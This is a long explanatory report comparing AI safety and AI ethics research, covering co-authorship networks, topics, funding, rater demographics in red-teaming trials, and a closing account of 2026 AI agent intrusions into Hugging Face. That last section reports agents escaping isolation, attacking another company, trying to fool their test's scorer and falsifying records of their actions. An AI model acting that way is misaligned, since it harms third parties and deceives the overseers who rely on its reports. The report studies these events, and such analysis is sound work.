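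Neither test deals with a problem in the labels. When two people write a paper together, its search terms count towards both of their scores. If Ana and Ben have written only two papers, both together and both on reward hacking, those papers link them and also give them matching labels. The method therefore produces some homophily automatically, which the random networks lack. Specialists in any two subjects would probably also write mostly with people in their own field. A comparison with another pair of subjects, such as translation and robotics, would show whether 83.1% is unusual.

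Other results suggest that the two fields are less separate than the homophily figure implies. Only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were within five links of each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled. But the share was even lower for ethics–ethics pairs, at 15.0%, and was 23.6% for safety–safety pairs, so an ethics author was slightly more likely to be within five links of a random safety author than of another ethics author. Ethics researchers seem to work in scattered groups, which explains some of their distance from safety researchers.

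The study's best-known claim, from Roytburg and Miller's abstract, is that 5% of papers carry more than 85% of the connections between the fields, but their detailed results concern authors. They traced the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety author and each ethics author, and 88.1% of these chains passed through the best-connected 5% of authors, about 228 people. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels, the figure was still 86.4%. Collaboration between the fields does depend on a small group, but mostly because a few people write with many others, whatever their subject.

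### What the papers are about

Silva and Oduro used 69,290 papers from ten conferences, also from 2020 to 2025. They used a language model to sort the papers by title and abstract into four classes: ethics, safety, reliability and explanation, and general machine learning. They instructed it to choose ethics or safety in unclear cases, and it put 8,374 papers in those two classes. A second model, given much longer instructions, then removed papers that mentioned safety or ethics only in passing, leaving 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers. It also recorded each paper's topic, methods and treatment of race.

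The number of safety papers grew from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of all accepted papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). The number of ethics papers grew from 318 to 1,213 but stayed at roughly 5% to 7% of the total, so safety narrowly overtook ethics in 2025. The two fields also differ in their subjects and methods.

| What the abstract shows | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions harm to people or social groups | 11.3% | 77.8% |
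| Mentions race | 0.4% (8 papers) | 10.5% (442 papers) |
| Uses automated measurements | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Analyses the inside of a model | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Includes a study of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Includes an audit | 0.4% | 4.9% |

Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, and six of those do so only because it is a label in their data. No safety paper mentions Black communities, while 77 ethics papers do.

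Catastrophic risk is also a surprisingly rare topic. Only 28 safety papers (1.3%) are mainly about control (ways to keep a model from doing damage even if it is working against its makers), scheming (a model hiding its real aims), dangerous-capability tests or biological risk. Nearly three-quarters are about interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming or training models to behave as intended. The typical safety paper therefore doesn't match critics' description of the field as obsessed with extinction, or the field's own public case for its importance.

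The figure of 28 probably understates interest in catastrophe. The study assigns each paper one main topic, so a paper on tricking a chatbot into giving weapons instructions would probably count as red-teaming. It also leaves out workshops, journals, preprints and company reports, where a lot of safety research appears. In a separate count, which used different rules and ran into 2026, the same four topics still made up only 101 of 2,328 safety papers (4.3%) at three large machine-learning conferences.

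### How reliable the labels are

Silva and Oduro had a second language model, from a different company, repeat the classification on samples of the papers. The two models agreed 98% of the time on whether to keep a paper. They agreed 85% of the time each on whether an abstract mentioned harm to people and on whether safety or ethics was central enough for the paper to stay in the study.

Those two 85% figures are not equally good, because models can agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

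kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For mentions of harm, chance would have produced about 50% agreement, so kappa is (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70, which is usually considered substantial. On whether a paper should stay, both models kept most papers, so chance agreement was higher, at about 72%, and kappa was only 0.46. The number of safety papers is therefore less certain than the share of them that mention harm.

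One of the two researchers then judged all 131 labels on which the models disagreed and sided with the study's model on 96 (73%). This check can't find mistakes that both models made. It also relies on one person who knew the study's aims, although that person sided with the other model on 18 of the 30 disagreements about the first sorting.

### How much the definitions produce the gap

Silva and Oduro defined safety narrowly, centring it on highly capable systems and risks such as misuse and loss of control, because AI companies use a similar definition in their safety policies. Under the researchers' rules, a paper on racial bias in a chatbot counts as ethics unless it treats the bias mainly as a safety problem in an advanced model. Silva and Oduro acknowledge that this makes their finding that race research belongs to ethics "partly true by construction", so they offer three checks that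 they consider independent of the label.

One check counts how often safety papers mention race at all. This check is less independent than suggested, because the classification rules had already moved most papers on racial bias out of the safety class. It does show that the remaining safety papers seldom mention race, even in passing.

Vocabulary is better evidence. Of 254 papers that deal with race in some depth, only three describe the racial harm in safety terms, with or without ethics terms. Some of the 254 study safety tools. For example, researchers found that filters for toxic language can harm people who write in African American English. They presented this as an ethics problem, though a safety researcher could have described it as a failed safeguard.

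Publication venue provides a last check that doesn't depend on how a model interprets the word "safety". Three ethics conferences published 139 of the 254 papers on race (55%), but only 2.5% of all papers in the study. Conferences on language technology published another 85, so a good deal of research on race does reach technical audiences.

The definition of harm also affects the comparison. An abstract that mentions only catastrophic risk does not count as mentioning harm to people or groups, so a paper on preventing an engineered pandemic that could kill millions might not count. The gap between 11% and 78% is therefore better understood as a gap in attention to social harm. It is still very large, and the low number of papers on catastrophe suggests that a broader definition would not close it.

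"Safety" also has different meanings in the two studies. Silva and Oduro found 4,317 papers in both datasets. They agreed with 81% of Roytburg and Miller's ethics labels but only 27% of the safety labels, and put most of the other safety papers in reliability or general machine learning. A paper on an image classifier that works on blurry photographs could count as safety research in one study but not the other. So the combined results don't show that the safety authors who rarely work with ethics authors are the same people who rarely mention race.

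An even broader definition would remove the boundary between safety and ethics papers. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Jacqueline Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider the simple view that AI safety research is any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. On this view, the 2018 face-analysis audit was safety research. The two philosophers find the view appealing but argue that it conflicts with how safety researchers and organisations talk about their field.

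### From topics to people

Even if the gap in topics is as wide as these studies report, that doesn't show that differences in researchers' backgrounds caused it. The main results don't include authors' demographics, discipline, earlier career or employer. Workforce counts don't supply the missing demographics, since nobody knows the gender or racial makeup of safety researchers as a group.

Silva and Oduro found that only 2% of interpretability papers mention social harm, compared with 22% of red-teaming papers. This suggests that what researchers are assigned to study can strongly affect whether they mention it. Someone who studies the numbers inside a model has little reason to mention discrimination in a 200-word abstract, whatever their gender or race. Background may still have affected who chose which topic, but a study would need to follow people's careers to find out.

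Silva and Oduro's explanation concerns researchers' beliefs more than their demographics. They draw on the theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argues that Western thought treats the well-off white man as if he represented all of humanity. They conclude that researchers decide what counts as a catastrophe by who is harmed, not by how severe the harm is. Their data fit this idea, and they stated beforehand which results would have contradicted their expectations. But they did not measure severity, so they cannot rule it out as an explanation. Researchers who cared only about the number of possible deaths might also have concentrated on weapons and loss of control.

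### Funding and shared commitments

Several other explanations don't depend on differences in gender or race between safety and ethics researchers. One is that safety researchers belong to a community that shares beliefs, methods and funding sources. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied this community through its online forums, career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers and prize competitions. According to Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), the team concluded that these activities sustain a common outlook, which members carry into companies, universities and policy organisations.

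In this account, a computer science student might join a reading group, find a forum on catastrophic risk, get career advice there and then apply to a funder with the same priorities. At each stage the student learns which problems matter. Two students with quite different demographic backgrounds could end up with the same research agenda. This would be an effect of both funding and professional background, since the community trains its members.

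Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* similarly describes researchers worried about existential risk as having built their own intellectual ecosystem outside universities. This could help explain why they seldom write papers with ethics researchers, who more often publish through academic conferences. But ethics researchers also have their own conferences, funders and shared assumptions, and Ahmed and colleagues chose not to examine that community in depth, so it is unclear whether the safety community is unusually close-knit.

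Funding probably explains less of the recent growth in safety papers than of the field's beginnings. At the three large machine-learning conferences, five of the nine safety papers in 2019 had a known link to a safety organisation or funder. In 2026, 150 of 954 did (16%). These figures leave out some links, but most of the growth came from people outside the dedicated organisations. However, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) appeared in the acknowledgments of 120 papers, about twelve times as many as the next philanthropic funder. Its early grants may also have shaped what later researchers, even those it never funded, considered a safety problem.

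The newsletter writer Leclerc says in *Closing the Gap* that ethics researchers have relied on a wider range of funders than safety researchers. In October 2025, ten foundations announced a coalition called Humanity AI, which plans to spend $500 million over five years on subjects such as democracy, education and work. Leclerc calls this about four times Open Philanthropy's annual spending on AI safety, which implies that Open Philanthropy spends about $125 million a year. The coalition's total is spread over five years, so it comes to $100 million a year. On Leclerc's figures, the two sources are therefore fairly similar in size, and each could lead researchers to different topics regardless of the researchers' demographic background.

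Employers may have a similar effect. Silva and Oduro point out that most AI companies' safety policies require action on weapons, cyber attacks and loss of control, but not on discrimination. Nvidia and Cohere are exceptions. A company researcher who carries out such a policy will test for the risks it lists.

### The argument about ideological origins

Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres offer a more hostile explanation. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page by Gebru's research institute, DAIR, they trace much of the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with human-level abilities across most tasks, to the Anglo-American eugenics tradition. Eugenicists wanted to improve humanity by controlling who had children. TESCREAL is the pair's acronym for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Several of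 these movements hope to use technology to overcome human limits, and longtermism gives great moral weight to people who may live in the distant future.

Silva and Oduro apply this argument to AI safety. They argue that the field inherited a way of ranking people by intelligence, and that this helps explain why its researchers do not treat racism as a catastrophe. Gebru and Torres's argument is mainly about why people want to build AGI, so if it is right, many safety researchers share an intellectual background with the builders whose systems they study.

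This history may not explain what safety researchers study now. An idea's origin doesn't determine whether it is true, as critics of standpoint theory also point out. Concern about losing control of machines is also older than effective altruism and longtermism. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that more capable machines would bring the "catastrophe" of machine dominance nearer.

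People can also accept one part of the bundle and reject the rest. The newsletter AI as Normal Technology, a prominent critic of extinction warnings, does not object to effective altruists' calculations of expected benefit for biological risk, but it strongly disagrees with longtermism and with applying the same reasoning to AI extinction. An author who works on dangerous pathogens need not believe in colonising space or in ranking people by intelligence.

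Critics can object to the intellectual origins of ethics research too. Silva and Oduro cite work by Abeba Birhane and colleagues, who also used Wynter's ideas and criticised AI ethics for its roots in Western philosophy. If troubling origins don't discredit ethics research, they can't by themselves discredit safety research. Gebru and Torres could reasonably reply that they object to values people still hold, not merely to where those values came from, but they would need evidence of what today's safety researchers believe. Most new safety papers come from outside the dedicated organisations, so the people writing them may have had little contact with these movements.

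### A division of labour

The gap could also be a sensible division of labour. Measuring discrimination in a hiring system takes knowledge of law and social science, while finding a hidden goal inside a model takes mathematics and a lot of computing power, and few people can do both well. If ethics researchers already have three conferences for work on unequal treatment, a safety researcher could reasonably leave the subject to them.

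A good division of labour would cover all the important problems and let specialists use each other's results. The two fields have related interests. Roytburg and Miller note that ethics researchers want companies to explain automated decisions, while safety researchers try to work out how models reach them. Roytburg and Miller suggest using interpretability tools in bias audits, and joint tests of whether a model both resists manipulation and treats groups equally.

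But the division between the fields can also cause problems to be missed. Silva and Oduro identified 91 papers on harm and trustworthiness tests, the only safety topic whose definition includes biased outputs. None of the papers dealt with race in any depth. Ethics researchers may be covering the subject adequately, but a company that consulted only its safety team could miss it. For example, a safety team might judge a language filter by how much toxic text it blocks and never check whose harmless messages it also blocks.

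There is little evidence that anyone planned the division. Researchers may have followed their training, friends and funders, and justified the result as specialisation. Interviews about how they chose their topics would be better evidence than abstracts.

### Whether catastrophic risk distracts from present harm

Many ethics researchers think the division does damage. In the version of their argument that Roytburg and Miller describe, attention to unlikely but enormous disasters takes talent, money and public concern away from harms that are already happening, often to marginalised groups. On this view, those groups have to wait for justice until someone has dealt with the unlikely disasters.

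Safety researchers respond with an argument about scale. Tegmark, who argued that other issues cease to matter after extinction, also said that extinction "is not something in the very distant future". If he is right about the timing, delaying work to prevent it would be reckless even for someone who cares mainly about discrimination, because extinction would kill the victims of discrimination too. But if extinction from AI is extremely unlikely, or if nobody knows how to reduce the risk, an extra researcher may do much more good by fixing a faulty welfare system.

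Roytburg and Miller report that some engineers also criticize ethics research, saying that demands for "justice" or "inclusivity" can be too vague for someone who has to change a model. This is a fair criticism of some work, but not of the 2018 face-analysis audit, which measured error rates and so gave companies a specific fault to fix.

Paper counts give little support to the claim that safety research displaces ethics research. While safety's share of papers grew about thirteenfold, the number of ethics papers almost quadrupled and their share rose slightly. Papers that deal with race in depth also increased, from 17 in 2020 to 69 in 2025. In 2025 about 88% of papers were about neither safety nor ethics, so new safety researchers probably came more often from ordinary machine learning than from ethics. However, the counts cannot rule out that ethics would have grown faster if safety had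 attracted fewer students and grants.

There is more evidence of competition for public attention. AI as Normal Technology reports that Coxon's resignation and extinction warning received orders of magnitude more attention than the real break-ins by AI agents that summer. It argues that people who predict extinction are sincere but wrong, and that the media favour their predictions over better-supported concerns. But the break-ins were a security problem, so extinction warnings may draw attention away from other safety problems as well as from discrimination.

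The same critics agree with safety researchers that governments spend far too little on preventing catastrophes. They cite a 2019 report estimating that adequate pandemic preparation would cost most countries only $1 to $2 per person a year. Governments did not carry out most of the expert panels' recommendations, and even after COVID-19 they funded only a fraction of what was needed. In their view, catastrophic risk and present harm are both neglected, and moving money from one to the other would be a poor solution.

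Whether safety and ethics research compete depends on who controls the money or time. A donor who cares only about extinction would probably not have paid for an audit of a hiring system, so their grants take little away from ethics research. But a government institute with a fixed budget has to choose between the two. When the British government dropped bias from its AI institute's focus in 2025, it kept research on loss of control, although its stated reasons were crime and national security, not extinction.

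## Testers and raters from different backgrounds in trials of language models

In trials of language models, people of different backgrounds test one model, or rate the same answers, for the same organisation. These trials give some evidence of whether people judge the same AI system differently, which counts of papers cannot show. Raters' demographic background has a small effect on what they consider harmful in these trials. There is much less evidence that testers' background affects which failures they find.

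### How a trial works

Most trials divide the work between testers, who try to make a model break a rule, and raters, who read the conversations and decide whether it did. In one of the most detailed trials, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024), in *STAR*, had 225 testers in the United States produce 8,360 conversations with a proprietary chatbot. A program wrote the instructions for each conversation by combining up to five elements:

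- the rule that the chatbot should break
- how aggressively to try
- the everyday use to imitate, such as looking up facts
- a topic, which the tester chose
- for hate speech and stereotypes, the group to target, such as Black women.

Two raters then judged each conversation on a four-point scale, from "definitely broke the rule" to "definitely didn't", and explained their verdicts. If their ratings were at least two points apart, a third person read both explanations and gave another verdict.

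Background could affect the result both when testers question the model and when raters judge its answers. A tester might think of a question that nobody else would ask, or a rater might object to an answer that others would accept. In some studies, testers judge their own conversations, so the two effects can't be separated.

Two trials whose testers and raters have identical backgrounds can still reach different results for the same model if they judge failure by different standards. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) reviews 76 red-teaming papers and applies eight ways of judging harm to the same outputs. The choice of method and cutoff changed the measured attack success rate and, in one comparison, which model looked more robust.

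### Who does the red-teaming

Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States for an early Anthropic study, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. Most came through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for small paid tasks. Of the 115 who answered a demographic survey, 52% were women, 82% were white and 64% had at least a college degree. Weidinger and colleagues deliberately recruited a more varied group, of whom 56% were women and 24% were Black.

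By comparison, women hold 27% of AI roles at AI companies, according to LinkedIn. Hired testers can therefore be far more diverse than builders, at least in gender. But testers have little influence over what they test for, because the researchers who design the trial choose the rules and instructions. In both of these studies, the researchers worked for AI companies.

The crowdworkers had mixed motives. Anthropic paid $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations, and some workers reused one question with small changes, which let them earn more per hour. Many also said they enjoyed the task and wanted to make AI less harmful. About 50 people produced 80% of the attacks, so the survey may not describe those who did most of the testing. Because the researchers collected the data anonymously, they could not check whether testers of different backgrounds attacked the model differently.

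In August 2023, DEF CON, an annual hacker conference, held a three-day public contest in which volunteers tried to find faults in eight models from leading AI companies. Weidinger and colleagues sorted samples of conversations from this contest, Anthropic's study and their own trial into 20 subjects. The table shows the share of each sample that three of these subjects made up.

| Subject | Anthropic's crowdworkers | DEF CON | STAR |
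|---|---|---|---|
| Help with malicious acts | 21% | 1% | 1% |
| Personal and financial data | 3% | 13% | 0.2% |
| Racism | 2% | 2% | 16% |

People at a hacker conference may well be more interested in leaked data than crowdworkers are, and professional security testers may interpret AI incidents in their own way. But the tasks also differed. STAR told many of its testers to target racial groups, which is a simpler explanation for its 16% than their backgrounds are. A contest may also favour failures that are easy to prove, such as revealing a secret number.

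Interviews suggest that red-teaming attracts people with different interests. Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed red-teamers for *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (2023) and identified subjects including security engineering, ethics, privacy, science fiction and toys. *Organization Matters* (2025) draws on interviews with 17 people in or close to red-teaming in China, including company engineers, outsourced testers, product managers, university researchers and a crisis management expert. More than half had less than a year's experience in red-teaming.

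### Raters' judgements of the same conversations

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) allows a direct comparison of raters. It uses conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into giving unsafe answers. In one part, 123 Americans of varied age, gender and race each rated all 350 conversations. The researchers excluded 19 of them for careless work, such as giving every conversation the same rating, which left 104. Each rater answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and company policy, and a single "yes" counted as a rating of unsafe. The other part covers 990 conversations, each with 60 to 70 ratings from people in the United States and India.

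The chatbot is long out of date, but people's reactions to an offensive answer probably change more slowly than the technology does.

Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, analysed the ratings of 252 people from both parts. With other traits held constant, ratings did not clearly differ by race alone or by gender alone, but they did differ for some combinations of the two. South Asian women were more likely than white raters to report a problem, while East Asian women were an estimated 53.5% less likely than white men to rate a conversation unsafe. The analysis also found a strong effect of age, but the paper's text and graph captions contradict each other on its direction.

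Differences on a single conversation can be much larger. In one, a user suggested looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replied that it would be there when the user got back. Of the 23 Black raters, 70% called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 white raters. Homan and colleagues chose this example to illustrate disagreement, so it is probably not typical.

### What a majority vote hides

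Many trials reduce the ratings to one verdict by majority vote. In a hypothetical example, seven raters from group A and three from group B judge two answers.

| Answer | Group A: "unsafe" | Group B: "unsafe" | All ten: "unsafe" | Majority verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 of 7 | 3 of 3 | 4 of 10 | Safe |
| 2 | 4 of 7 | 0 of 3 | 4 of 10 | Safe |

Everyone in group B objects to the first answer and nobody in it objects to the second, yet both answers pass with the same score. If the first answer insults group B, the company can't see the judgement it needed in the result. Publishing the total of four out of ten would not help, because only the separate votes show who objected.

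One remedy is to average the two groups' rates. The first answer then scores 57% (the average of 14% and 100%) and fails, while the second scores 29% and passes. However, averaging gives each member of group B more than twice the weight of a member of group A and makes the result depend on very few people. If one of the three people in group B had accepted the first answer, its score would fall to 40% and it would pass again.

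In the lynching case, a majority of all 104 raters considered the reply unsafe, but a panel of only the white raters would not have flagged it. Most rating tasks use three to five raters per conversation, according to Aroyo and colleagues, so a panel can easily include nobody from a group that a reply offends.

Disagreement can also come from confusion about the task. Some STAR raters thought a fictional story full of stereotypes broke the rule against promoting them, while others thought the rule did not apply to fiction. A clearer rule might settle such a dispute without changing the raters.

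### Raters from the group under attack

STAR also tested whether raters judge differently when they belong to the group that a conversation targets. The researchers usually matched raters to the group, but gave some conversations to outsiders. Raters from the targeted group judged that the chatbot had broken the hate-speech rule in 50% of cases, compared with 41% for outsiders, a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance. For the stereotypes rule, the figures were 44% and 41%, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The paper's combined figures for the two rules are less reliable than the separate ones because it gives the outsiders' combined rate as 30% in one place and 38% or 39% in others.

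The raters' explanations suggest that insiders and outsiders differed in what they objected to, not just in how sensitive they were. Insiders objected more often to indirect references and flattering stereotypes. Outsiders seemed more likely to object when the chatbot failed to challenge a user's offensive remark, but also more willing to accept a disclaimer as enough.

There are two reasons for caution about the nine-point gap on hate speech. Only 17% of the conversations had both insider and outsider raters, so the comparison is mostly between different conversations. STAR's instructions also told matched raters that people in a group are best placed to recognise harm to it and that their own backgrounds made them suitable, which may have encouraged them to find harm.

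### Differences between groups and within them

Later trials have used larger pools of raters and mostly found small differences between groups. *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar method to AI-generated images. The researchers recruited 637 raters in 30 groups of similar size, defined by gender, age and ethnicity, to judge 1,000 images together with the prompts that produced them.

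The probability that a randomly chosen woman gives a higher harm score than a randomly chosen man is 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The largest ethnic gap was between Black and white raters, with a probability of 0.57. Between the youngest and oldest groups, the probability was only 0.503. When the raters estimated how harmful other people would find an image, the probabilities fell to 0.52 for gender and 0.53 for ethnicity.

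Even these gaps may be larger than usual, because the researchers favoured images that trained raters had already disagreed about. *Just a strange pic* (2025) suggests that women and non-white raters may have been more sensitive to harm in the kinds of images that more often showed people like them. That would fit a limited version of standpoint theory.

To find out whether culture matters beyond age, gender and ethnicity, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, searched 1,062 records for suitable datasets. Only eight recorded both demographic traits and where raters came from. The analysis treats a rating as a sum of four parts:

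rating = overall average + rater's strictness + item's harmfulness + unexplained remainder

The researchers then added group traits and measured how much of the variation in strictness between raters these explained. Age, gender and ethnicity together explained about 5% on average. Cultural zone, which groups countries whose people give similar answers in surveys of values, also explained about 5%. In six datasets, cultural zone improved predictions even after the researchers had allowed for demographics.

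Most of the variation between raters is therefore within groups. For example, if strictness follows a bell curve in each of two equal-sized groups, and group membership explains 5% of the variation, a random member of the stricter group would be stricter than a random member of the other about 63% of the time. A difference this small is too weak to predict one person's verdict, but it could change the result on borderline items. Saakyan and colleagues estimate that ratings that ignore culture would label roughly 10% of items safe even though people in a particular part of the cultural map consider them unsafe.

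*PluriHarms* (2026) reports that ten of 13 demographic and psychological traits significantly predicted harm ratings, but together they explained only about 2% of the variation. Most of the variation came from the prompts, since some requests are much more harmful than others.

Raters' personal values may predict their ratings better than group membership does. *Who and What?* (2026) looks for traits that predict ratings in two separate sets of raters from a cross-national dataset. Only the moral value of care, which the researchers measured with a questionnaire, did so in both sets by itself. One pattern among Egyptian raters appeared in only one set, so even a carefully chosen sample of Egyptians may not represent other Egyptians. Saakyan and colleagues acknowledge that moral values predict ratings better than demographics do, but say that collecting data on them is costly.

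### Trials across countries and languages

Local testers have an advantage when a stereotype is unfamiliar abroad. *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge*, a page by IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, describes a November 2024 event in which experts in culture, languages and AI from nine Asian countries tested four models for stereotypes about groups in their own countries. They produced more than 1,000 successful prompts. Before the event, the testers had helped to identify the three main bias concerns in each country, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Executive Summary*. Their knowledge therefore influenced which biases the trial covered, which is unusual for testers.

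The participants' professional backgrounds may have varied less than their nationalities. Japan's six participants came from two universities, a national research centre on language models, the government's AI safety institute and a deep-learning association (University of Tokyo, 2024). The next challenge involved more than 80 people from 14 Asian countries, but the organisers had them look for data leaks instead of stereotypes (IMDA, 2026). That change of task would have changed the findings regardless of who took part.

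Several multilingual tests from 2026 also rely on local raters:

- *Pluralis v0.1* (2026) uses three bilingual people from the place concerned to rate each answer, and asks about safety and cultural appropriateness separately.
- *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) uses two native speakers in each of ten countries, half of whom are also the paper's co-authors.
- *BabelSafe* (2026) uses ten speakers of the relevant language to check each item in a sample.

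These are sensible ways to avoid obvious mistakes, but they assume that local background matters without testing whether it does. A test would also need outsiders who understood the language to rate the same answers. *BabelSafe* does show that local raters are far from unanimous. They agreed with the dataset's labels on only 72.6% of chatbot responses, though its designers had deliberately made those responses hard to judge.

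### Whether insiders find different failures

STAR has the best evidence on testers. Half of the attacks on a demographic group came from testers who belonged to it and half from outsiders. Insiders got the chatbot to break some rule in 41% of conversations, compared with 35% for outsiders. They got it to break the specific rule in their instructions in 26% of conversations, compared with 29% for outsiders. Neither difference was statistically significant.

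This result does not settle the question, because a success rate does not show whether insiders and outsiders found the same kinds of failures. STAR also assigned both groups a rule to break and a target, which may have removed much of the advantage of knowing where to look. A better test would let both groups explore freely and then have people who do not know the testers' backgrounds compare the failures.

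A South Korean study shows how testers can use personal experience. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, recruited 20 students and graduates of universities outside Seoul, whom many Koreans regard as less able than graduates of the capital's prestigious universities. Working for 45 minutes each, they made a total of 82 attempts to draw out this stereotype and judged 52 successful. One participant, who worked as a private tutor, had heard that local parents wanted only graduates of prestigious universities, and based a test on what such a parent might say.

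An outsider might not have thought of that situation. But the study included no outsiders, and the participants judged their own results, so it cannot show that insiders find more failures or different ones.

### Expertise as a rival explanation

Professional background may matter more than demographic background. In the smaller part of DICES, Google's safety experts and the majority of the crowd disagreed on 34% of the conversations. Only the experts considered the conversation unsafe in 30% of cases, and only the crowd did in 4%. Some of this gap is probably because the experts write the guidelines for raters and so know the rules better. They may have recognised more breaches of company policy without being better at recognising harm.

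Judging some risks takes expert knowledge that membership of a demographic group doesn't provide. Anthropic's crowdworkers asked the model how to build a bomb or make methamphetamine, and Ganguli and colleagues were unsure whether their raters knew enough about weapons or chemistry to judge the answers. In STAR, medical professionals and fact-checkers judged the rules that needed their knowledge. Kim and colleagues cite earlier research in which medical professionals found clinical risks that technical teams had missed.

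Weidinger and colleagues argue that lived experience can also be a form of expertise. On that view, different tasks need testers with different experience. Someone who has faced discrimination in hiring may notice a coded insult in a chatbot's advice about job applicants, but that experience doesn't help them check a drug dose.

### Objections to matching by group

Matching can rely on stereotypes. STAR's instructions gave the example that women are best placed to judge targeted harassment of women. A woman who is given such a conversation to judge may feel she should speak for women in general, although women often disagree with one another. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), a later analysis of DICES, does not claim that identity causes people's safety judgements and warns against using group results to predict what an individual will value.

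The categories can also be too broad. STAR matched testers and raters under a single label, "Asian". But Homan and colleagues had found that South Asian women were more likely than white raters to report problems, and East Asian women were less likely. Averaging the two groups as "Asian women" could hide both differences, and a rater from one group might be no better a match than a white rater for a stereotype about the other.

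Weidinger and colleagues also defend matching as a matter of legitimacy, because the people an insult targets arguably have a stronger claim to decide whether it is offensive, whether or not they judge more accurately. But matching also gives the most hurtful material to the people it is most likely to hurt. In the Korean study, participants' distress rose sharply during the task, and the researchers recommended follow-up support for five of the 20. Participants also reported a greater sense of agency, and 14 said 45 minutes was too short.

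Kim and colleagues considered applicants' group membership and also asked them to describe their own experience of the stereotype. They turned away seven who showed signs of trauma.

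## How safety researchers and security practitioners read the 2026 agent intrusions

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that carries out many steps on its own, such as writing and running programs. Many safety researchers saw a failure of alignment, because the agents had pursued aims OpenAI did not intend, and they expected more capable agents to do worse things. Many security practitioners saw a company that had neglected basic precautions. Their professions probably explain part of the disagreement, but the two groups also had different assignments and audiences. Some people who knew both fields accepted both explanations of the break-in.

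### The incident and its investigators

OpenAI was measuring how well several models could exploit flaws in software, so it ran them with weaker safeguards than its public products have. It had meant to keep the agents off the internet, but hundreds of them reached it, attacked Hugging Face over several days and obtained a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, before it knew whose agents were responsible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company connected the attack to its own tests on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

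OpenAI investigated with outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike. METR, a third-party evaluator, and Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, ran a separate inquiry into the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, according to their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Both reports came out on 26 August.

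The agents had also gained control of part of OpenAI's network, but Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* points out that the outside inquiry did not cover what happened there afterwards. Outsiders therefore had independent evidence about how the agents behaved, but had to rely mostly on OpenAI's own account of its security.

### The case for a failure of alignment

The outside inquiry found that most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face wanted to learn how to fool the automatic scorer for their test. The agents wrongly believed that it would also check whether they had found the answers in the intended way. Contrary to a common belief, they were not looking for the answers themselves, which they had already worked out how to get. Agents also falsified records of what they had done, and some ended their own runs early to help the others. The investigators' search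 found between three and six cases in which an agent briefly considered alerting a human, but none did so.

OpenAI's analysis suggests that training contributed to this behaviour. Attempts at complex cheating became more common during a training run that helped produce the main model involved, and the training rewarded some of those attempts. The agents also rarely gave up. For 198 of the test's 898 tasks, no OpenAI model had produced a correct answer before the incident. Those 198 tasks made up 22% of the test, but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another.

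Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, drew the most alarming conclusion. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), she called the attack a major warning that might be the last, and stressed that this was her personal view. Platformer quotes her as writing that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She expected that within six months (by about the end of February 2027), the best agents would probably be able to keep copies of themselves running secretly inside an AI company. This forecast is specific enough to check, but the 50% figure is harder to assess because there is no agreed way to measure the distance to a takeover.

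Others agreed that the problem lay in the models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation* that better infrastructure would not be enough if models kept improving. He said that companies would have to change how they train models, and that nobody knew how to do so. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, said that no company had a robust solution and that Anthropic should act as if the incident had happened there.

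### The case for a failure of precautions

Several security specialists blamed OpenAI within days. Origo's *Emberi hiba okozhatta a mesterséges intelligencia szokatlan kibertámadását* (2026), which relays reporting by TechCrunch, quotes four of them. Martin Boone, a security researcher, thought the incident looked like human error, because a properly isolated test should have no physical connection to the internet. Dan Guido, founder of the security company Trail of Bits, pointed out that OpenAI had let the isolation fail while the models' safeguards were off.

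The August report gave them better evidence. In late May, an internal OpenAI team had noticed that an agent was reaching the internet and using an unauthorised message board. In early July, heavy agent activity caused an outage in a shared service. The leaders who handled the outage did not know about the message board, so the company repaired the service and resumed testing, and its agents soon got out again. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed several such signs or failed to act on them.

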